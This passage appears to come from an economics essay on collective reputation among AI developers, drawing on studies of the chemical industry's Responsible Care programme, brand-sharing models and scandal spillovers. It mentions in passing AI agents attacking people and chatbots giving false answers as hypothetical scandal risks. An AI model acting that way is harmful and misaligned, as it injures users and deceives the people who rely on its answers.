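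*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit penalties at the time, so a firm could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

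The simple model shows why a shared standard appeals to firms of this kind. Suppose the average record is 60 and *s* is 0.8. A developer with a record of 40 then has trust of 56, and one with a record of 90 has only 66. Being judged with the others raises the first developer's trust by 16 points and lowers the second's by 24. A joint label that makes members look more alike therefore helps the developers with the worst records.

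Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found a benefit that the earlier study had not measured. An accident at one chemical firm lowered the share prices of others, but by less after Responsible Care began. The programme therefore seems to have protected firms from one another's accidents, even though its members were slow to clean up.

The implications for the public depend on why the spillover shrank. If investors had become better at telling safe firms from dangerous ones, each firm would bear more of the cost of its own accidents and have more reason to prevent them. If the programme had only reassured investors about all firms, including the dangerous ones, it would have weakened that incentive. King and Lenox's results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Investors' reactions are also a poor guide to the public's, since investors may have been responding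 mainly to a lower risk of new regulation.

A joint body can do more if it punishes members. In the example with six developers, the culprit bears only a third of the damage from its scandal. If the body fined it an amount equal to the other two thirds and gave the money to its rivals, the culprit would bear all of the damage. The rivals would also have a reason to look for violations, although they might be tempted to make false accusations.

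Expulsion is another possible penalty. Tirole analyses the case where the group is a firm and the members are its workers. Customers can't tell who made a particular product, so they judge the firm, and the firm dismisses workers it catches doing poor work. The threat is effective only if the job is worth keeping. A firm with a bad reputation charges low prices and pays low wages, so its workers have little to lose and quality stays poor. An association of AI developers would face the same difficulty, because expulsion could hurt a developer only if users knew and trusted the association. The White House accord, which no court can enforce, starts in much the same position as Responsible Care did.

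*The Economics of Collective Brands* argues that sharing a brand name can lead to more efficient investment in quality for experience goods, which buyers can judge only by using them. A small developer may have too few users to build a reputation of its own, so nobody would notice if it invested in honesty. If it shares a label with other developers, users' experience with any one of them affects the reputation of all. But the argument depends on buyers learning about quality through use, and users often never discover whether a chatbot's answer was true.

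### Standing apart

A developer with a better record than its rivals would rather have users judge it separately. If it could reduce *s* from 0.8 to 0.4, it would keep two thirds of the trust its honesty earned instead of one third, and it would lose half as much trust when a rival had a scandal. Rivals with worse records would be worse off, so it can't expect them to help.

The simplest way for a developer to set itself apart is to make a commitment that others have not made, as Anthropic did with its pledge on embedded evaluators. OpenAI's matching pledge is good for users if both companies keep their word, but it left Anthropic with little to distinguish it from OpenAI. A commitment that dishonest rivals would find expensive to copy, such as a promise to compensate users for false answers, sets a developer apart for longer.

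A developer would probably do better to publish comparable figures for years before any scandal, so that users already have a record to judge it by. The inspected milk exporters had evidence of their innocence, but it did not help them once the scandal had broken. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the Volkswagen study advises firms that share a collective reputation to plan for it to turn bad, especially if they have benefited from it for a long time.

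Roehm and Tybout found that after a rival's scandal, a company's denial helps if people have already begun to suspect the company, but can backfire by giving them the idea if they haven't. A developer may therefore lose trust by announcing that its own agents have never attacked anyone, at least among users who had never wondered about it.
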